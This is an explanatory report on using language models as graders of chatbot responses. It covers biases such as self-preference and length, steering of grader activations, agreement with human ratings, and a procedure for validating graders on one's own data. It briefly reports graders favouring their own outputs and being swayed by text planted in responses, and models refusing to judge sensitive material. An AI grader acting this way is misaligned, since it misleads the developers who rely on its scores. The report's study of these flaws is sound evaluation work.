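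Responses that already have a 5 can't reveal a bias that raises scores, and high relevance scores are common. In DeShong and colleagues' study of a coach for dental hygiene students, between 91% and 99% of each grader's relevance scores were at the top of the scale. If the developer uses only responses that scored 3 or 4, some will have got an unusually low score by chance and would score higher on a second grading even if unchanged. The developer can avoid this problem by grading the chosen originals again and using the new scores for comparison.

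The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the rubric saying that repetition earns no credit, then repeat the test to see whether it worked. If it didn't, the developer can report average length next to the average score, or compare only responses of similar length. Matching by length requires no extra calls but leaves fewer responses to compare. Cutting all responses to the same length is a bad idea because it removes useful content along with the padding.

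### Self-preference

A grader may also favour its own text. Zheng and colleagues compared win rates under model graders with win rates under human raters and found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers by 10% and Claude v1 by 25%. But both graders also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so they drew no conclusion.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery and colleagues, proposes that models favour their own writing because they recognize it. On news summaries, models that were better at recognizing their own writing also favoured it more. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, because something else about the text could cause both.

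One candidate is familiarity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token given the tokens before it))

A model tends to give its own writing a low perplexity because it generates tokens to which it assigns a high probability. Ansari and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that graders rated low-perplexity text higher than people did. On this account, a grader could favour its own work without recognizing it, and would also favour other text that resembles what it would have written, including text by related models.

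A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. A grader can also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this. It selects questions on which the grader's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measures how likely the grader is to vote for its own answer. It then replaces that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's, and measures how likely the grader is to vote for the replacement. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference.

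The control removed most of the measured self-preference. On AlpacaEval questions, the probability that Qwen2.5 7B chose its own worse answer was 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points higher than for other models' worse answers. Across reproductions of four earlier experiments, the grader's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, and Gemma 2 9B was still 22.9 percentage points more likely to choose its own answers. The control may also remove too much. If graders favor familiar text in general, that preference also raises the scores of other models' answers, and the subtraction cancels the part they share.

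Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without differences in writing style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average score than the other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but most other graders also gave Kimi's sets high scores. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the graders, and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same scores, self-preference fell to 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

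This is good evidence that models don't automatically favour their own choices, but it is weak evidence of how they grade ordinary chatbot responses. The sets contained no writing by any of the models, so the experiment couldn't detect any self-preference caused by familiar wording.

Ansari and colleagues did find self-preference in written answers. They compared the rank each grader gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight graders ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was about the same (1.26) when the prompt contained no rubric.

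The method slightly exaggerates the effect, because a grader that moves its own answer up must move others down. If every grader moves its own answer up by x places, the other seven each fall by x/7 on average. The measured gap is then x + x/7, so a gap of 1.22 means a real shift of about 1.07 places. A larger uncertainty is whether the graders were wrong. Comparing the ranks different graders give the same answer controls for answer quality, but it doesn't show which grader is right, and doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

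The scores in the same study were less consistent than the ranks. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other graders did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower. Yet GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the others did. It probably grades all answers strictly, but its own less strictly. A raw difference in scores can't show this bias, so a fair test also has to measure how strict each grader is in general.

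Suppose a developer compares chatbots A and B using several graders. One grader comes from the same model family as A, and the others come from neither chatbot's family.

| | Chatbot A's responses | Chatbot B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Grader from A's family | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Average of the other graders | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Difference | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The grader favours A, the model from its own family, by 0.4 points relative to the other graders. It scores A's responses 0.2 points lower than they do and B's responses 0.6 points lower, and −0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.4. Comparing the grader with human raters instead would make the test stronger, since all the model graders may share a preference, but human ratings cost far more.

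*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) shows why the second column matters. Five of the nine graders had also written some of the answers. Four of those five marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other families did. The calculation doesn't subtract general leniency, so a grader that accepted too many answers from every model would also seem to favour itself.

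DeShong and colleagues compared gaps this way and detected no preference for a grader's own family. On relevance, scored from 0 to 1, the Qwen grader favoured the Qwen-based coach slightly less than a neutral grader did (a difference of −0.010, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.006). This is evidence against a large effect in that setting. However, most relevance scores were at the maximum, and both coaches had been trained on text written by Claude, which may have made them sound less like their own families.

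Together, these studies suggest that some graders have a real self-preference, that older measurements exaggerated it, and that it can change how close competitors rank. It is still unclear how much it affects a single relevance or fluency score on Azure's scales.

Hiding the author's identity is an easy remedy, but it isn't enough. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled the same sets as either "your own selection" or another model's, and the "your own" label raised scores by about 0.4 points whether or not it was true. But in Ansari and colleagues' main result, the bias was 1.24 places even though the answers had no names, and revealing the names reduced it slightly, to 1.15. The models may not have connected a product name with themselves as readily as the words "your own".

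*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends a stronger remedy, reserving one model family for grading and keeping it out of every system being tested. This may mean paying a second provider or using a weaker grader. It also doesn't fully remove the bias, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which graders favoured the outputs of models that behaved like them, as well as their own. A panel of graders from several families spreads the risk but multiplies the number of model calls.

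### Style over accuracy

Wu and Aji tested whether polished but false answers could score higher than true ones, and found that graders rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is plausibly because a grader can see a grammatical mistake in the response itself but needs knowledge or a source to find a factual one. A grader that misses the error can prefer the false answer without being strongly drawn to its polish. The recent results described earlier fit this explanation, since graders mostly ignored changes in style but often failed to respond to changes in quality.

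A developer can measure how polish and factual errors affect a grader's scores by writing four versions of each response: plain and true, polished and true, plain and false, and polished and false. Each false version should contain one clear error that the grader could reasonably detect. Suppose the average relevance scores are 3.9, 4.2, 2.8 and 3.3, in that order. Polishing adds 0.3 points to true responses and 0.5 to false ones, or 0.4 on average. An error lowers the score by 1.1 points in plain responses and 0.9 in polished ones, or 1.0 on average. Accuracy affects this grader's scores more than polish does, but polishing a false response recovers nearly half the points lost to the error.

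The best remedy is to give the grader a source or a reference answer and score accuracy separately. The added text makes every prompt longer, and somebody has to keep it up to date. Another option is to rewrite all responses in the same plain style before grading, but this takes an extra call per response, and the rewriting model may correct or introduce errors.

### Language and dialect

Azure's coherence and fluency evaluators support only English, so a score of 3 may not mean the same thing in another language. Relevance may transfer better, because it depends less on judging grammar. Philipp and colleagues' study of 3,800 German medical questions gives some support for this. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the doctors' consensus about as well as a single doctor did (kappa of 0.69 against 0.71), but two 4-billion-parameter models reached only 0.44 and 0.33. The models graded short answers for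 correctness, not fluency, and the study had no English version for comparison, so it can't show whether grading in German reduced accuracy.

A grader may also mistake dialect for error. "The car needs washed" is normal in Scotland and parts of the United States, but a grader may lower the fluency score for it. That is bias if fluency means how easily the intended readers can understand the text, but it follows from the definition if fluency means standard written English. If familiarity explains self-preference, graders should also give lower scores to dialects that are rare in their training data, though the experiments on self-preference don't test this.

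To check for language or dialect bias, a developer can have fluent speakers write the same 50 responses in two languages or dialects, then compare the relevance scores in pairs, as in the padding test. The average difference should be close to zero because the content is the same. To check fluency scores, the developer needs ratings from people who speak each language or dialect. Translating responses into English before grading can help with relevance, but it adds an extra call and some translation errors. It also makes fluency scores useless, because the grader would be scoring the translator's English.

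### Bias in a model's internal activations

All these tests compare a grader's inputs with its outputs. Xu and colleagues also examined what happens in between. They had seven graders score answers from 1 to 10 before and after superficial changes, such as adding a note about earlier reviewers' opinions. Changes meant to make an answer look worse lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B, while changes meant to make it look better changed the average by only 0.02 and 0.18 points, respectively.

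With Llama 3.1 8B, a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered scores by 1.56 points. Oddly, a note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered them, by about 0.46. A statement that the answer had been carefully revised raised scores by about 0.78. More generally, text inside a response can influence the grader that scores it.

For three open models, Xu and colleagues then recorded the activations, which are the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They subtracted the activations h for an original answer from those for its altered version. Summarizing these differences over many answers gave a direction v for each type of bias. They could then add some amount of this direction while the model was grading:

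h' = h + α × v

With a positive α, the model scored unaltered answers as if they contained the biasing text. With a negative α, its scores for altered answers returned almost to their original level. A random direction of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the result wasn't due to just any disturbance of the network. Swapping one bias's direction for another's at least halved the effect, so the directions were partly distinct.

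In the experiment, changing these activations was enough to produce or remove biased scores, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may also arise in other ways. They found the directions using cases in which the score had moved by at least two points, so the directions may describe strong biases better than weak ones.

The grader's internal activations could also help identify doubtful scores. A simple classifier used them to predict when a superficial change would lower a score by at least one point. On three collections it had not seen before, it ranked a randomly chosen affected case above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. Hosted models such as GPT-4.1 don't provide access to these activations. A developer with an open-weight grader could use such a classifier to choose responses for human review, but would first need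 altered answers to train it on, and would have to retrain it after changing the grader.

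## How closely model grades agree with human ratings

Researchers compare a model's grades with human ratings to check whether the grades are right. Bias tests show only whether the grades change for reasons that shouldn't affect them. The comparisons with human ratings range from almost perfect agreement to agreement worse than chance. A published agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows who the raters were, what they rated and which statistic the researchers used.

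### The two results from 2023

GPT-4's reputation as a grader rests mainly on two results from 2023. OpenAI has since retired the model, but papers from 2026 still cite the first result to support newer graders.

That first result is Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons in MT-Bench. Agreement here is the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person pick the same winner on a randomly chosen question. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a conflicting result counted as a tie. It also scored answers one at a time, with the higher score winning. These are the results for the opening questions:

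| | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 scoring single answers, and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |

The well-known figure comes from the right-hand column, which excludes every vote involving a tie, or 36% of the votes when GPT-4 compared pairs and 42% when it scored single answers. With ties counted, GPT-4's single-answer scores, which are closer to Azure's method, agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. The gap was wider on the follow-up questions, where two people agreed 67% of the time and GPT-4's single-answer scores agreed with a person 59% of the time.

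GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other because individuals sometimes depart from the majority view. If each person picks the majority's choice with probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.81 when p is about 0.89. A grader that always picked the majority's choice would then agree with a random person about 89% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, so its choices were close to the majority's, assuming that all the questions were about equally contentious.

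Agreement also depended on how much the two chatbots differed in quality. It was about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing, and nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, an early open model that often failed to answer the question. A developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%.

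*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) sampled 20 ratings from GPT-4 for each summary in SummEval, averaged them, and measured the Spearman rank correlation between the averages and the experts' scores.

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |
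| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

GPT-4's grades matched human ratings far more closely than scores based on word overlap did. Compared with UniEval, a much smaller model trained for evaluation, GPT-4 was clearly better on relevance but only negligibly better on coherence.

The exact correlations are a little uncertain. Liu and colleagues print an average of 0.514, but the four figures in their table average 0.536, and *Check-Eval* (2024) quotes G-Eval's fluency correlation as 0.455. Chiang and Lee also noticed a flaw in the fluency test. G-Eval's published prompt used a scale of 1 to 3, while SummEval's raters had used a scale of 1 to 5 with different criteria. In Chiang and Lee's own tests with GPT-3.5, this kind of mismatch significantly lowered the correlation.

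### What a correlation of 0.5 means for one response

Suppose human and model scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5. The model's scores then account for 0.5² = 25% of the variation in the human scores. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, guessing the average human score for every response gives a typical error of 1 point. Using the model's scores to predict the human ones reduces that error only to √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87 points.

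For two randomly chosen responses, the chance that the grader ranks them as people do is

1/2 + arcsin(0.5) / π = 2/3

If the people and the grader each pass half of the responses, the same formula shows that they agree on pass or fail for two-thirds of the responses, compared with one-half by chance. Such a grader may still be good enough to rank whole systems, but it is a poor basis for blocking individual responses.

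A correlation of 0.5 is more disappointing because experts usually did better on SummEval. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports that a single expert's scores mostly tracked the experts' average substantially better than ChatGPT's did. One exception was ranking whole systems by fluency, where ChatGPT's correlation was 0.889 and one expert's was 0.843.

This kind of baseline can overstate how well people agree, however, if the average includes the expert's own score, so a fair baseline leaves that score out. If three experts' scores correlate at 0.5 with each other, each expert's scores correlate at 0.82 with the average of all three, but at only 0.58 with the average of the other two.

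### Tests across many tasks

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) combined 20 collections of human ratings, with more than 70,000 rated items, into JUDGE-BENCH and tested 11 models on it. In most cases, they gave the models the human raters' instructions and told them not to explain their answers. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.50 on graded scales and an average kappa of 0.28 on categories such as acceptable or unacceptable.

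The averages conceal large differences. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results on graded scales, averaged over the qualities rated in each collection. The human column compares one rater with all the raters combined, apparently including that rater, so its figures may be somewhat too high.

| Collection | GPT-4o | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| DailyDialog (conversations) | 0.69 | 0.79 |
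| NewsRoom (news summaries) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Topical Chat (chatbot replies) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Persona Chat (chatbot replies) | 0.22 | 0.61 |

When the ratings were categories, GPT-4o's kappa with human raters was 0.84 for whether a response followed ordinary instructions, but between −0.20 and −0.24 on three sets of safety ratings for conversations. Models often refused to judge sensitive material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced the missing verdicts with random ones. Random verdicts would only pull kappa towards 0, so refusals can't explain the negative values.

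No model agreed best with human ratings on every dataset. On SummEval, the open model Mixtral-8x22B reached 0.54, while GPT-4o reached only 0.35. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples and rewording the prompts brought no consistent gain. Every model agreed with people better on human-written text than on machine-written text. This is a concern for grading chatbot responses, but the two kinds of text came from different collections, so they may also have differed in difficulty.

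Thakur and colleagues chose a much easier task in *Judging the Judges*, a 2024 paper that shares its title with the 2026 work on length bias. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and 13 graders marked each answer correct or incorrect using the accepted answers. Individual human raters matched the majority 98.5% of the time, or 0.96 on Scott's pi, a statistic that corrects for chance much as kappa does. The best grader, Llama 3 70B, scored 0.88.

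Most graders agreed with people on well over 80% of the answers. Yet some with more than 90% agreement gave a model a total score more than 10 points from the human score. Whether errors affect the total depends on their direction. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a grader wrongly accepts five answers and wrongly rejects five, the total is still 60. If the grader wrongly accepts ten and rejects none wrongly, the total is 70, although agreement is 90% in both cases. The total can't be off by more than the share of disagreements, so a gap above 10 points presumably arises because the agreement figure is an average over all nine models. Even graders with a pi above 0.80 were off by up to 5 points.

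Model graders matched humans much better on rankings than on individual grades. Mistral 7B had a pi of only 0.66, but its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.99 for a simple check of whether the accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response. Both methods made similar mistakes with every model, which changes the total scores but not the order. The order was also fairly easy to get right because the nine models ranged from small Llama 2 versions to GPT-4 Turbo.

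### Evidence from 2026

The German medical questions used to test self-preference also provide one of the best recent comparisons with experts. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians independently mark five models' answers to the same 200 questions, with reference answers available. To get a fair human baseline, the researchers compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.71, as mentioned earlier. Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with the consensus of all ten was 0.69.

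Two physicians compared with each other had an average kappa of only 0.612. If Philipp and colleagues had used that as the baseline, Gemini would have appeared to beat the doctors. A consensus is steadier than any one person's ratings, so almost any competent rater agrees with it more than with another individual. GPT-5.4 Mini, the next best grader, had a kappa of 0.616, which is about the same as for two physicians but clearly below the proper baseline.

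Raters could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never did. The study excludes abstentions when calculating kappa, so this difference doesn't lower the models' kappa.

Some of the closest agreement comes from computer security. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model grader decided whether a reported flaw in a program matched a known one. Two doctoral students in security agreed with each other on all 50 findings they checked, and the grader agreed with them on 48. Both errors were matches that the grader rejected. The 95% interval for its agreement is about 87% to 99%.

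Legal writing gave more mixed results. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 AI-written appeal judgments. The grader's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.77 for whether the verdict was consistent with the real one, 0.71 for logical reasoning, 0.63 for applying the law and 0.45 for consistency with the facts.

Agreement was weaker still when the task was to interpret what someone meant. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote one-sentence explanations of what speakers were trying to express in interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the explanations using the ready-made metrics in Amazon Bedrock. Four trained raters scored 60 of the explanations, with three raters for each.

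When Han and colleagues averaged the scores for each model, the human and automatic rankings correlated at 0.60. With only five models, that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). They suggest using the automatic scores to eliminate weak models, because both rankings put the same two models at the bottom. A random ranking would put those two at the bottom one time in ten. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, which is easy to notice.

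The individual disagreements are more informative. One speaker exclaimed, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model explained that the speaker was astonished. The raters gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5, but the grader read it too literally and gave it the equivalent of a 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't explicitly stated it. Another speaker's remark included the words "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model turned it into a description of extensive experience as an educator. The raters gave that 2.22, but the grader gave it full marks, apparently because it shared a topic with the original.

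*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies that correlated model scores with experts' scores. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Studies that compare graders only with each other, such as DeShong and colleagues' work on the dental hygiene coach, don't belong in such a list, even if they sound like validation.

### Why the results differ so much

Agreement between GPT-4 and human ratings depends partly on how easily a rater can check the criterion. *ToolFlow* (2024) shows this in a single study where GPT-4 and four doctoral students rated the same 50 conversations.

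| | Naturalness | Coherence | Helpfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (kappa) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Correlation of GPT-4 with people | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 agreed most with people on the criteria where people agreed most with each other. Similarly, the graders in JUDGE-BENCH did well at judging the steps of maths solutions and badly at judging how engaging a reply was. AppellateGen is a partial exception, because consistency with the facts had the lowest correlation even though it sounds easier to check than logical reasoning. A criterion is only easy to check if the grader can find the relevant facts, and a court case may contain hundreds of them. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that investigate hacked servers, reduces this problem by having graders mark the agents' reports against 280 checkpoints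 written by security experts. The checkpoints specify what an agent should have found and how it should have responded.

On graded scales, every model in JUDGE-BENCH correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up, while experts apply stricter standards. They call this explanation speculative, and the evidence for it is indirect because the experts and non-experts mostly rated different collections. Where both groups rated the same conversations for safety, GPT-4o's kappa was about equally bad with each (−0.20 and −0.22). Still, high agreement with non-experts is a weak reason to expect high agreement with experts.

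The third reason is how much the responses vary in quality. Like the intraclass correlation (ICC), an ordinary correlation falls when the responses are closer in quality, even if the grader's errors stay the same size. Published studies often pool responses from good and bad systems, while a developer usually grades responses from just one system.

*Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) shows that a grader's agreement with human ratings can vary widely between the systems it grades. ChatGPT scored 100 summaries from each summarization system, and its correlations with the human scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.49 for fluency and from 0.17 to 0.49 for coherence, depending on the system. A single correlation for the whole collection would have been a poor guide to how well the grader worked on any one system.

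### When the human ratings are uncertain

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the standard, but human raters disagree with one another, and their disagreement can make a grader look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues examine this in *Beyond correlation* (2024) and warn that a single overall correlation can hide serious faults in a grader's scores.

In a hypothetical set of 100 responses to be marked pass or fail, the right verdict is clear for 20, and two raters agree on those 98% of the time. The other 80 are so unclear that everyone is in effect guessing, and any two raters agree half the time.

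| | Clear responses (20) | Unclear responses (80) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 98% | 50% | 60% |
| Grader and a person | 75% | 50% | 55% |

The grader is 23 points behind people on responses with a clear correct grade, but only five points behind overall. The overall gap looks small because it includes unclear responses. If all 100 responses were unclear, even a grader that flipped a coin would match the human level exactly.

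To address this, Elangovan and colleagues propose grouping the responses by how much the human raters disagreed and reporting the results for each group. This requires more than two raters. In the example, two raters would agree by chance on about 40 of the 80 unclear responses, which is more than the number of clear ones. Five raters would all agree by chance on only about five of the 80.

How closely current graders agree with human ratings depends a lot on the statistic used. Rao and Callison-Burch also measured how well each human rater matched the average of the others on six of their collections. In this table, the exact-match figures are for their three main language-model graders, and the weighted kappas are averages over those three and a classifier.

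| Collection | Exact matches: graders | Exact matches: one rater | Weighted kappa: graders | Weighted kappa: one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 14–30% | 51% | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FED (single replies) | 58–61% | 64% | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED (whole conversations) | 47–57% | 65% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 65–72% | 55% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR (Topical Chat) | 59–66% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
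| USR (Persona Chat) | 58–61% | 73% | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The graders beat a single human rater on four of the six collections by weighted kappa, but a single rater beat all three graders on four of the six by exact matches. On both FED collections, the graders did better than a single rater by kappa and worse by exact matches. The human kappas there are so low (0.36 and 0.29) that beating them isn't much of an achievement. On the essays, where human raters agreed more with each other, the graders did far worse than a single rater. They scored the essays lower than people did, and may have read the scale differently because Rao and Callison-Burch gave them a rewritten rubric.

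People may also disagree because more than one score is reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues study this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Suppose 100 responses fall between two levels of Azure's relevance scale, and every rater would accept either a 3 or a 4 for each. When raters must choose one score, most pick 4, which becomes the official label. Grader A gives 70 of the responses a 4 and the other 30 a 1. Grader B gives half of them a 4 and half a 3. A matches the official label more often than B, 70% to 50%, even though the raters would accept all of B's scores and only 70% of A's.

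In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, the usual methods selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. They recommend considering three choices together: how to ask raters for their judgments, how to combine those judgments, and how to compare the result with the grader's. Asking raters to mark every acceptable score takes little extra effort and would have revealed the problem in the example.

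Ratings by ordinary users can also be swayed by how a chatbot is described to them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with a chatbot on three tasks after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its abilities. Those who read the overstated description began with a higher opinion of the chatbot, and the difference shrank with use but didn't disappear. How much participants' opinions changed depended on whether the chatbot met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, while the quality of the work they produced had no detectable effect.

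GPT-5 graded that work, so the finding depends on a model grader, although Morabito and colleagues checked it against human raters. The finding also concerns general impressions of a chatbot, and may not apply to trained raters who score single responses without knowing their source. It is still a reason to hide from raters which system wrote a response.

Raters should not see the grader's score either, because it can sway them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts reviewed a grader's scores. One largely agreed with 74% of them and the other with 71%, but they might have chosen different scores if they had seen only the responses. Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's verdicts on comparisons where GPT-4 had disagreed with them. People found the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing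 to change their own choice in 34%.

### Whether agreement shows that a score is valid

The best argument that agreement with human ratings shows a grader's scores are valid depends on what the scores are for. If a developer wants to know which answer users prefer, users' preferences are all the grader has to predict. A grader that predicts them as well as another user could is valid for that purpose.

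A similar argument applies to experts. A company that would accept one qualified reviewer's score has little reason to reject a grader that is just as close to the consensus of the other reviewers. Philipp and colleagues' study nearly meets this standard, because its ten physicians worked independently and its baseline left each one out in turn. All ten physicians could be wrong, but that risk exists whenever a company relies on medical experts.

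One objection to relying on agreement with human ratings is that two sets of scores can agree for different reasons. Suppose longer answers tend to be more complete, so length correlates at 0.6 with human ratings of relevance. A program that only counted words would also reach 0.6, higher than any of G-Eval's four correlations on SummEval. Its scores would look reasonable until a developer used them to improve a chatbot and got longer answers that were no more relevant. Bavaresco and colleagues add that people and models may agree because they share biases, in which case more human ratings would only make the biased scores look better supported.

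A grader that is interchangeable with one reviewer also can't replace a group of them. A consensus is more reliable than an individual because different reviewers make partly different mistakes, but a grader has the same tendencies on every response. Using several models helps less than it should because their errors overlap. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when their classifier was most confident but wrong, language-model graders repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% that independent errors would have produced.

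Much of the disagreement depends on whether the human rating is what the grade is meant to measure or only evidence about it. If the grade is meant to measure users' preferences, agreement with a representative group of users is most of what is needed to show that it is valid. Human ratings of accuracy are only evidence, and their reliability depends on what the raters knew and could check. The physicians had medical training and a reference answer, while a crowd worker judging an unfamiliar claim may have neither.

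Raters who faithfully applied Microsoft's rubric for Azure's fluency score would give a plain, correct sentence a 3, and so would a good grader. Their agreement would show that the grader follows the rubric, but not that the rubric rewards the kind of writing the developer wants. Agreement still matters, because a grader that disagrees with careful raters is hard to defend. To rule out the word-counting explanation, a developer also has to change one quality at a time and check that the corresponding score changes.

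### What is known about Azure's three scores

Microsoft's comparison with seven experts included relevance but gave no figure for it, and left out coherence and fluency. None of the studies described here used Azure's current prompts for the three scores. G-Eval's correlations of 0.58 for coherence and 0.51 for fluency are probably the nearest substitutes, since SummEval's definitions resemble those in Microsoft's older star prompts. But those correlations come from a retired model that graded news summaries, and the current rubrics define both criteria differently.

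Han and colleagues' results for Bedrock are closer in one respect, because they come from a packaged product that developers use as it is. Bedrock gave full marks for coherence to 59 of the 60 explanations that people also rated, usually commenting that the explanation was logically cohesive. The human raters saw differences in coherence, and their averages for the five models ranged from 4.06 to 4.86 out of 5. Azure describes five levels of coherence and its scores may vary more, but it could have the same problem with one-sentence answers. Developers can't learn from either set of results how well Azure's scores would match human ratings of their own chatbot's responses.

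## Validating a grader on your own data and correcting its results

To find out how well a grader works on their own chatbot's responses, developers need people to rate some of those responses. They can then use the same ratings to correct the grader's pass rates and averages.

### The procedure

For the swimming pool's chatbot, the steps would be:

1. Write down the decision that the scores will serve. The pool might release a new version only if at least 80% of its responses deserve a 4 or higher for relevance.
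2. Collect real queries and responses, with enough poor responses to show whether the grader catches them. Set half aside for the last step.
3. Have at least two people rate every response with the grader's rubric. They shouldn't see each other's ratings, the grader's scores or which version wrote the response.
4. Measure how often the raters agree, both as a percentage and as kappa. This is the human baseline. If it is low, rewrite the rubric and have them rate the responses again. Then have them settle their remaining disagreements so that each response has one label, but keep the original ratings.
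5. Run the grader on the first half, with the settings planned for everyday use.
6. Read every response on which the grader and the label differ. Some will be the grader's errors, some will be the raters' errors, and some will show that the rubric is unclear.
7. Revise the prompt and repeat steps 5 and 6. If the revision changes what a score means, people have to rate the responses again.
8. Run the final prompt once on the half set aside, and report that result.

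The last step matters because a prompt can look good by luck. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on 50 responses, and each prompt would agree with people 80% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will agree with people on about 88% of those 50 responses. A developer who revises the prompt again after the final test needs to test it on new responses.

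Human ratings are the most expensive part, so it makes sense to rule out bad graders before collecting them. DeShong and colleagues start with inexpensive checks for missing scores, scores outside the scale and criteria on which every response gets the same score. They then test for bias and collect expert ratings last.

The easiest way to find poor responses is to pick ones the grader failed, but this can make the grader look much better than it is. Suppose the grader passes 900 of 1,000 responses and fails 100, and people label 50 from each group. They find 5 bad responses among the passes and 40 among the fails, so the grader seems to have caught 40 of 45 bad responses, or 89%. But the 5 represent about 90 bad responses among all 900 passes, and the 40 represent about 80 among all 100 fails, so the grader caught about 80 of 170, or 47%.

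A developer who samples this way has to weight the results as in the example. Developers can also find poor responses through user complaints or generate them with a weaker model, although the weaker model's mistakes may be easier to catch than the chatbot's usual ones.

### How many responses to label

The table shows 95% intervals for a grader that agrees with the human labels on 80% of the sample. The last two columns assume that one response in ten is bad and that the grader catches 80% of the bad ones.

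| Labelled responses | Interval for agreement | Bad responses in the sample | Interval for the share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67–89% | 5 | 38–96% |
| 200 | 74–85% | 20 | 58–92% |
| 500 | 76–83% | 50 | 67–89% |

Fifty labels are enough to find major faults in a prompt, but not to choose between two decent graders. About 200 is a sensible minimum for the final test. If the grader is meant to block bad responses, the number of bad responses in the sample matters more than the total. With 100 good and 100 bad responses, the interval for the share of bad responses it catches narrows to 71–87%.

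### Whether the grader can stand in for a person

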